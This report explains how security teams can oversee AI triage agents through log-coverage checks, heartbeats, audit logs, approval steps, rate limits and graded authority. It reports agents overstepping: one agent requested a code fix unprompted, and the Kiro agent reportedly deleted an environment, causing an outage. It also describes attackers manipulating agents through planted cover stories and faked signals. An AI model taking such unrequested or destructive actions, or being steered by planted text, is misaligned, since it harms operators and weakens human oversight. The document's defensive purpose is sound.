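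Late records are harder to handle because a gap can appear and then close. During a Datadog incident in May 2026, some metrics were flowing for most customers at 02:59 UTC, while others caught up only by 04:13, according to status updates quoted by Pingoru (2026). A general recovery notice at 02:59 would have been too early for an agent that needed the slower metrics.

Some systems also load new records before old ones. De Vesine and colleagues explain that several Datadog services can now skip ahead after an outage to show live data sooner, which is useful to an engineer who needs to know what is happening now. But if an agent investigating an alert from two hours ago checks only the time of the newest record, it could conclude that the source is working and miss older records that have not loaded yet.

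### Evidence outside the allow-list

An allow-list can also hide an attack even when every log is complete. The shop's allow-list covers the cluster, the payment application and the cloud account, but not the system that builds the shop's software. Suppose an intruder steals a developer's password, logs in to that system and adds malicious code to the payment application. The shop's usual deployment account then installs the new version.

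When the `checkout` pod contacts an unfamiliar address, the agent finds an innocent explanation: the usual account installed a new version an hour earlier. The evidence against that explanation is in the build system's log, which the agent has no tool to search. The model has no reason to request that log, so the program never refuses a request, and nothing in the record of the investigation reveals the gap. Raising the call budget wouldn't help.

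Adding every log to the allow-list would fix this, but it would also give a manipulated agent access to much more data. A SOC can instead list the sources each type of alert requires and compare them with the allow-list. If a required source is missing, the SOC can give the agent a narrow search, such as one that returns only who changed a given version. If it can't, the program should not let the agent dismiss that type of alert.

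The person who writes the list of required sources can also forget one. An engineer can look for omissions by tracing past and staged attacks through the logs to see whether the agent was allowed to read every source that revealed them.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short record that a source sends at regular intervals, even if nothing else has happened. If a mail server normally sends one every minute, an hour with 60 heartbeats and no failed logins was probably quiet, while an hour with neither is a gap in reporting. MITRE ATT&CK recommends a periodic check of this kind to confirm that all expected machines are reporting to the central console and that nobody has added an unexpected exclusion.

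The check needs a list of expected machines from somewhere other than the log store, because a list built from the store's records would omit any server that never sent one.

 

In one accidental failure from *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a working agent system, a scheduled job was missing. The installer reported success even though the system had rejected the installation, another check looked for only one of two possible warnings, and the missing job left no log to search.

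A heartbeat shows that a source can send records, but not that it sends the right ones. If an administrator turns off logging for failed logins, the mail server can keep sending heartbeats. An intruder who controls the server can also leave the heartbeat running.

The agent should not be able to change heartbeats either. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system in which an agent finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but in the program running the agent, any text in the file activated an instruction to send a bare acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The system now blocks the agent's file tools from writing to such files.

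Heartbeats can also raise false alarms. During an AWS outage in October 2025, health checks failed on working parts of a load-balancing service because new machines had not yet received their network settings. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, automatic responses then took working capacity out of service, and engineers had to turn some of them off. A missing heartbeat should therefore stop the agent from dismissing alerts and notify an engineer, but not automatically restart or disconnect anything.

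### A coverage check before each dismissal

If a program already requires certain searches before the agent can dismiss an alert, it can also use heartbeats to check that the records were complete. Ordinary code runs this check after the model proposes a verdict.

```python
def missing_coverage(alert, searches):
    problems = []
    for source in REQUIRED_SOURCES[alert.type]:
        complete = [s for s in searches
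                    if s.source == source
                    and s.succeeded
                    and s.covers(alert.hosts, alert.window)
                    and not s.hit_result_limit]
        if source not in ALLOW_LIST:
            problems.append((source, "agent cannot search it"))
        elif not complete:
            problems.append((source, "no complete search"))
        elif has_gap(source, alert.hosts, alert.window):
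            problems.append((source, "records missing or late"))
    return problems
```

The program accepts the dismissal only if the list of problems is empty. The function `has_gap` looks for missing heartbeats, a backlog, sampling and expired records throughout the search period. If the check crashes, or the alert type has no list of required sources, the program should escalate the alert.

Testing whether a request succeeded isn't enough, because the response can still be wrong or incomplete. According to AWS, its support site was designed to bypass an internal account service if that service failed. During the October 2025 outage, the service returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass didn't start and the site blocked legitimate users. A triage program can similarly mistake a well-formed but incomplete search result for a complete one.

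Blocking dismissals when a required source is incomplete leads to more escalations. If an alert requires six sources, each complete 99% of the time, and their gaps are independent, all six are complete about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). The program would then block up to 6% of dismissals. These figures are invented to show how a long list of required sources can add escalations.

During a large outage, almost every dismissal would fail the check. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a month would send analysts about 90 alerts in six and a half hours, which they might manage. The Illinois SOC would receive more than 20,000 in that time. A busy SOC would therefore have to send the most severe alerts to analysts, hold the rest, and investigate those again when the missing records arrive. In a case like SentinelOne's, that delay could give an intruder more than 20 hours.

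### A second way to collect the same evidence

A SOC can also collect important evidence from two sources. For example, the application in the `checkout` pod could log its own connections while the network equipment records them separately. If the network records contain 900 connections and the application's log contains none, someone should find out why, even if no other rule has raised an alert.

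The two routes have to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two log stores is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. But if half of each store's downtime comes from a login service they share, both are unavailable at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Engineers can look for such dependencies by switching off a shared service during a test and checking whether both stores still work.

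Records from another layer can also correct a wrong diagnosis. In a third failure from *When Errors Become Narratives*, investigators rejected six explanations over several weeks. The operating system's audit log then showed that scheduled programs lacked permission to read the disk.

A second copy of every log would be expensive, so most SOCs would probably copy only a few sources, such as logins and administrators' actions. The second copy should use separate credentials so that an intruder can't delete both copies with one account. A short local buffer can also help with outages. De Vesine and colleagues traced part of Datadog's data loss to systems that confirmed receipt of data before storing it safely, and the company now saves data to disk as soon as it arrives.

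### A separate record of what the agent did

The agent's audit log should record the alert, each search and its result, any refused calls, the verdict and the result of the coverage check. Levine and colleagues found that an application's log may contain an agent's final request without the prompt or tool result that led to it. They recommend recording the person who started the work, the agent that made the request and the account that the receiving service accepted. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell an agent's search from an engineer's. Their post is a company's own report. It gives no error rates and promotes Datadog's product for monitoring agents.

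This log should be outside the SIEM, in storage where the agent's program can add entries but not change or delete them. It will then survive a SIEM failure, and an intruder who controls the SIEM can't erase it. The log may contain passwords and customer data copied from search results, so only a few people should have access to it.

A separate audit log lets the SOC compare the agent's recorded searches with the SIEM's search history. A search that appears only in the SIEM's history may mean that someone else is using the agent's credential, while one that appears only in the audit log suggests that the SIEM's history is incomplete. The comparison would not catch agents that nobody has registered. Levine and colleagues found agents at Datadog that contacted model providers directly, and an inventory based on the company's approved gateway would have missed them.

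If a SOC learns after an outage that its login records were incomplete between 14:00 and 16:00, it can also use the audit log to find every dismissal that relied on those records and rerun those investigations. Without the audit log, it would have to reopen every alert from the affected period or leave any mistakes uncorrected.

### Planted test events

Heartbeats test whether a source is sending records, while a planted event can test every step that should follow. For example, a program might enter a wrong password for a test account on the mail server every hour, then check that the failed login reaches the SIEM, that a rule raises an alert and that the agent's search tool can find the record.

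Cloud companies use a similar method to detect outages. They run probers, which are programs that regularly send test requests to a service. In an October 2026 incident report, Google Cloud said that probers and automated monitoring had alerted its engineers to a loss of contact with equipment in part of its London region. This is evidence that probers can detect a large outage, but not that planted events would catch a missing security log.

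Planted events can also test exclusions. An engineer could use the agent's credential from the wrong machine and check that an alert appears. If none appears, the exclusion is too broad. This is one of the few ways to find such a mistake before an intruder does, because a suppressed alert looks the same as no suspicious activity.

The test events need their own exclusion, or they will fill the analysts' queue. If that exclusion matches a fixed user name, an intruder could use the name to hide. The test program should instead give each event a new random code and store the code where only the checking program can read it. The checking program can then close the one alert that matches the code and leave any others open.

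An hourly test can leave a gap unnoticed for almost an hour. The triage program could wait for the next successful test before making a dismissal final, which delays closure but doesn't add to the analysts' work. However, the test covers only the kind of record it plants. Receiving a planted failed login from the mail server doesn't show that the server also records successful logins, which may be the only records an intruder with a stolen password leaves.

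## When should a triage agent be allowed to do more than read?

A SOC can reasonably let an agent take an action without asking when tests show that it rarely takes that action wrongly, somebody will notice its mistakes, and waiting for a person would do more harm than those mistakes. The SOC has to check these conditions separately for each kind of action, because wrongly closing an alert and wrongly disconnecting a payment server cause very different problems.

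### Five levels of authority

| The agent may | Harm if it is wrong | Can the SOC undo it? | Delay it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A slow SIEM or leaked data | Not a leak | The time an analyst needs to gather evidence |
| Recommend | An analyst follows bad advice | Yes, until someone acts on it | The time needed to plan a response |
| Close an alert | An attack continues unseen | Yes, if someone discovers the mistake | The alert's wait in the queue and its review |
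| Contain (isolate one machine) | An employee can't work, or a service stops | Usually within minutes, but lost sales stay lost | The wait for an analyst, often longest at night |
| Change production | An outage, lost data or a new weakness | Sometimes, but a deletion may be permanent | The wait for an engineer |

Closing alerts is riskier than its place in the table suggests. Jessurun and Franklin (2026), in *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2*, describe an agent at their company, TRM Labs, and call automatic closing the lightest form of autonomy. An analyst can reopen a closed alert in seconds, but may never learn that the agent was wrong to close it. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the employee using it will probably call the help desk within minutes. A SOC might therefore let an agent isolate ordinary laptops before letting it close alerts about stolen passwords.

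### Whether to wait for a person

Some companies keep the agent read-only and leave every change to people. Brett Candon, a vice president at Dropzone AI, says in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that the triage agent his company sells has no privileges to change anything in a customer's systems. Papapanagiotou also starts from read-only access in *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, a talk about diagnosing outages at Amazon. Papapanagiotou would permit a change only with a preview, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation.

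The case for leaving changes to people is that an agent can identify an attack correctly and still choose the wrong response. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI company Cerebras, told SC Media that agents often lack the business context to foresee what a fix will do. He has seen agents recommend fixes that were not the best option. Other fixes were sound, but engineers couldn't apply them until they had worked out what else depended on the system. Bansal was describing his own experience and gave no figures.

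Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, would instead base the agent's authority on the consequences of each action. In an IT-Online article, he recommends little or no approval for actions that have limited effects and are easy to reverse, such as isolating one laptop. The agent would need approval for actions that have wider effects or change access rights, and it could never take some of them. He argues that early detection achieves little if the response then waits for one person, and that leaders might accept that 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be wrong. He presents no data on how often agents are wrong.

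Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, argues for giving agents more authority as they build a track record. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, written from inside the company, claims that waiting leaves alerts uninvestigated while attackers speed up. Its main evidence is that one customer cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees a month. These figures measure investigation, so they can't show whether faster containment prevented harm or how many containments would have been wrong.

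Surveys don't answer this question either. In Dropzone's own survey, 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their SOC. About 23% wanted a system that investigates from start to finish on its own, and 22% wanted one that does so with human approval. A quarter worried that wrong investigations or actions would harm security. The questions about autonomy were about investigation, but a team that welcomes automatic investigation may still object to automatic containment.

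A simple calculation shows when each side is likely to be right. Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, D the number of minutes an approval takes, h the harm the attack does per minute, and C the cost of isolating the machine by mistake. If the approver would catch every mistake, isolating the machine immediately is better when:

p × D × h > (1 − p) × C

Suppose approval takes 30 minutes and an attack costs 100 dollars a minute (all amounts here are invented). If isolating a laptop by mistake costs 200 dollars, isolating it immediately is better than waiting for approval whenever p, the probability that the attack is real, is above about 6%. If isolating the online shop's payment server by mistake costs 50,000 dollars, p has to be above about 94%.

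In the earlier projection for 10,000 alerts, AIDA escalated 213, of which 97 came from attacks, so p for an escalated alert was about 46%. That would justify isolating the laptop but not the server. However, 54% of the isolations would be wrong, far more than Slankamenac's 1% or 2%. To lower that to 2% while catching the same number of attacks, AIDA could escalate only about 2 of the 9,900 benign alerts, instead of 116. An agent might manage this on a few well-understood types of alert, but probably not on everything a SOC receives.

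The formula doesn't account for an attacker who wants the machine isolated. If p comes from past alerts, an attacker who can make a healthy server look compromised could cause the agent to isolate it.

### Two agents in use

Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an incident response agent at Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. It joins an incident after an alert, so it does more than triage. It can read production logs, open a channel and post messages in Slack, and draft a report afterwards. It can't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems, and the SIEM records every action it takes.

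In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before a human arrived, then asked a coding agent for a fix over Slack. Nobody had instructed it to make that request, but it stayed within its permissions. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Anthropic has since made such requests a regular part of its process.

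An agent that can post messages can therefore cause changes it has no permission to make, if another agent acts on those messages. Before the upgrade, the worst outcome Anthropic could construct was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. Afterwards, the worst outcome was a proposed code change containing a production log line. That assessment still seems too optimistic, because the agent could have requested a harmful fix that looked reasonable to a tired reviewer. Clinton concludes that designers should limit an agent's access and actions without relying on the current model's limitations.

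Clinton also judges that the agent reads no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack are internal. But his definition of untrusted content includes anything an attacker could plausibly write, and ordinary web logs contain a lot of such text. He is right only if Anthropic's logs exclude text from outsiders.

TRM's agent has more authority over alerts. It reads every alert posted to a Slack channel and has about 25 tools, mostly for reading. It closes alerts that match known low-risk patterns, flags those that need a person's judgment, and escalates the rest with the evidence it has gathered. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Shaffer, 2026) reports that the agent closed about 238 alerts in 30 days, or 17% of the total. That implies about 1,400 alerts, which would have cost about $400 to triage at TRM's reported $0.29 per alert. The copy cited here is hosted by the company whose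 monitoring software TRM uses.

TRM doesn't report how many of the 238 closures were wrong. Even if analysts had checked them all and found no attacks, the error rate could be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. But the narrow scope limits the damage, because the other 83% of alerts still reach people. Elastic's pipeline, covered earlier, lets a model close a much wider range of alerts.

The agent can also approve changes to infrastructure code if they are of a type on a short list, such as formatting changes or added read-only permissions outside production. A person still has to merge every change. For irreversible actions, the agent posts a risk report with "Proceed" and "Cancel" buttons, and the program waits for a click.

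### What commercial agents may do by default

AWS and Microsoft sell agents that diagnose outages rather than triage security alerts, but their permission settings would suit either task. AWS DevOps Agent starts with read-only access. AWS recommends granting it only read permissions, but warns that overly narrow access may keep the agent from finding a root cause in a shared network or database.

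On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its DevOps agent the ability to change resources. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes the company's documentation and tests the feature. An administrator has to create a separate role for changes and turn the feature on. The role from AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* permits almost everything except services that manage identities and accounts, but the agent never receives all of those permissions. An operator has to approve each change, and the agent then gets a temporary credential that works only for that operation and resource.

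AWS also keeps a list of supported changes. It refuses some changes, including deleting resources and altering the boundaries on the agent's own permissions, even when the role permits them and an operator approves. In one of Takayama's tests, the agent proposed to reopen a database's firewall but could not do so because that operation was not on AWS's list. In another, it proposed a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. These two tests, which used staged faults, show that the controls work as described, but not how often the agent's proposals are right.

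A month earlier, Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, gave the agent full administrator rights and asked it to count events in an audit log. The query scanned 6.25 gigabytes and then failed, because the query service has to write its results to storage and the agent couldn't write there even with those rights. A strict read-only rule therefore blocks some searches, because they can't return anything without a write.

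AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of three simultaneous investigations per agent space, the container for one agent's settings and accounts. Customers can request a higher limit. A custom agent must finish within an hour. *Quotas* lists no maximum number of tool calls per investigation, so the quotas restrict simultaneous work more tightly than they restrict a single wasteful run. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, AWS has introduced Ops Agent as the next version of this product, so customers should check which settings carry over.

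Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels a customer can choose: Reader, which allows diagnosis, and Privileged, which also allows changes. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent proposes a change and waits for approval (Review) or makes it without asking (Autonomous). *Run Modes*, an unofficial demonstration page, lists Review as the default and recommends it for production incidents.

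When a Reader agent needs to make a change, it can ask an administrator to lend it their permissions. Microsoft explains that during a deep investigation the agent can reuse this authorisation for every operation in the task, and then goes back to its own identity. One authorisation can therefore cover several operations, whereas AWS asks about each change. Customers could also overlook a gap in Review mode. Microsoft describes approval as covering operations on Azure infrastructure, while other actions can proceed under the customer's response plan.

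Microsoft's agent can also connect to other clouds. Its connections to Google Cloud start with read access, and choosing write access doesn't add any permissions on Google's side. Google Cloud advises companies to run agents in isolated containers with few privileges to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do.

### When an agent acts too readily

Some models readily use whatever power they have, as the experiments by Yang, Bu and colleagues and in *LogJack* showed. Triage tests also give a rough idea of how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine if every escalation triggered an isolation. On SIABench's 80 false alerts, the mistaken isolations would have ranged from none for GPT-5 to 34 for GPT-4o mini. These agents were only asked to label alerts, and they might be more or less careful if they could act. To find out, a SOC would have to test the agent in a copy of its network, with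 the isolation action available.

The best-known report of harm from an agent with write access involves software engineering, not security. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region.

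Both accounts could be true. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, as Amazon argued, but an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can carry out a bad plan and cause an outage before anyone has read the plan. A triage agent should therefore have its own account and never use an analyst's. Clinton recommends this for agents that do one job, and warns that it becomes unclear who is accountable when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

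In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to use safeguards outside the model to limit what a system can do, such as denying privileged tools to a model that reads email from outsiders. A triage agent reads text from outsiders in many investigations. If a SOC followed the advice strictly, the agent could propose an isolation, but a person or fixed code would have to confirm it using fields that outsiders can't write to.

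### How approval, dry runs, rate limits and rollback work

Suppose the shop's agent finds strong signs that an intruder controls the `checkout` pod. It proposes to isolate the pod by blocking its network traffic. This cuts off the intruder but preserves the pod's memory as evidence, which deleting the pod would destroy.

When an operation needs approval, the program pauses the agent and shows a person the exact operation. In AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a request has its own identifiers, and the reply has to return them with "APPROVED" or "REJECTED", which ties the decision to one paused call. The program should then run exactly what the person saw, because otherwise a manipulated agent could get approval to isolate one pod and isolate another. It should also reject an approval that arrives after the pod has changed. The person's click has to go directly to the program, as it does at TRM, because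 a model that reads "yes" in a chat might apply it to the wrong request.

The approver also needs evidence not written by the agent. In the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, requiring the agent to state a reason would not have helped, because the planted text supplied a false one.

A dry run tests a change without making it. With `--dry-run=server`, a Kubernetes cluster checks a request as usual but doesn't save the result. Amazon's `DryRun` option for virtual machines only checks whether the caller has permission. Neither check shows whether a change would stop customers from paying, so before isolating a pod, the program should also list the pod's current connections and how many other pods could take over its work.

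A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a period. For the shop, it might let the agent isolate two pods an hour, and never more than one of the three `checkout` pods at a time. An attacker who fakes signs of intrusion on every `checkout` pod could then disconnect only one of them. The program has to count actions across all alerts, as with call budgets, and ask a person once the agent reaches the limit.

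The program saves the previous settings before making a change, so it can roll back the change if it was wrong. It can also end an isolation automatically, say after 30 minutes, unless an analyst extends it. This time limit protects the shop if nobody is available, but an intruder may wait for the isolation to end, so the program should alert an analyst beforehand. A ban on deletions can complicate rollback, because undoing an addition often means deleting it. The SOC should rehearse the rollback with the credentials it will use in an emergency.

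### Why approving every step can become routine

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests for approval a day and 198 of them are right. Checking each for two minutes would take more than six and a half hours. An approver who clicked "Approve" without reading would still be right 99% of the time. If the two mistakes were hard to notice, that approver would rarely hear about them, and the approval step would mostly add delay.

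A SOC can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent take reversible, low-impact actions without approval and blocking actions it would never approve. Slankamenac similarly argues that people should use their judgment to set policies and make the most important decisions. Who approves also matters. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* limits approval in Review mode to administrators, which helps only if an administrator is available and knows the system.

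The SOC can test whether approvers still read the requests by occasionally inserting a harmful one, such as a request to isolate the wrong server. The program records the approver's answer and blocks the action either way. If approvers accept two of 20 such requests, approval alone can't make a dangerous action safe.

### Conditions for more or less authority

A SOC should grant authority for one type of alert and one action at a time. Before granting it, the SOC can run the agent for a few weeks, recording what it would have done while people decide without seeing its answers. The thresholds below are examples, and each SOC would have to choose its own.

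| Authority | Evidence for granting it | Reasons to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Close one type of alert | Analysts check 300 proposed closures and find no attacks. The agent escalates every staged attack of that type, including those with planted cover stories. | A missed attack or incomplete logs |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | The share of correct proposals is well above the break-even point. Staff can reconnect a laptop within 15 minutes. | The share falls below that point, a reconnection fails, or the agent reaches its hourly limit |
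| Make one kind of production change, with approval | The change passes in a test copy of the system, and engineers have rehearsed the rollback. Approvers reject at least 19 of 20 harmful test requests. | An outage, a failed rollback, or approvers who accept more than one test request in 20 |

As with the closing queries, 300 checked closures support a limit of only about 1%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 checked closures, which would take TRM more than a year at about 238 closures a month.

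Whenever its model changes, an agent should lose these permissions until it passes the tests again, because a model upgrade alone gave Anthropic's agent an unexpected behaviour. Repeating the tests is cheap if the SOC has saved the alerts and their evidence. At TRM's cost per alert, testing on 300 alerts would cost 87 dollars.

Code outside the agent should withdraw the authority, because a manipulated agent may not report its own mistakes. According to MarketBeat, the airline Delta built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. A SOC would usually want a less drastic switch that returns the agent to reading and recommending, so it can still help the analysts who take over its decisions. If nobody is on duty at night to take over, the SOC has to arrange cover before it gives the agent any authority it might need to withdraw.
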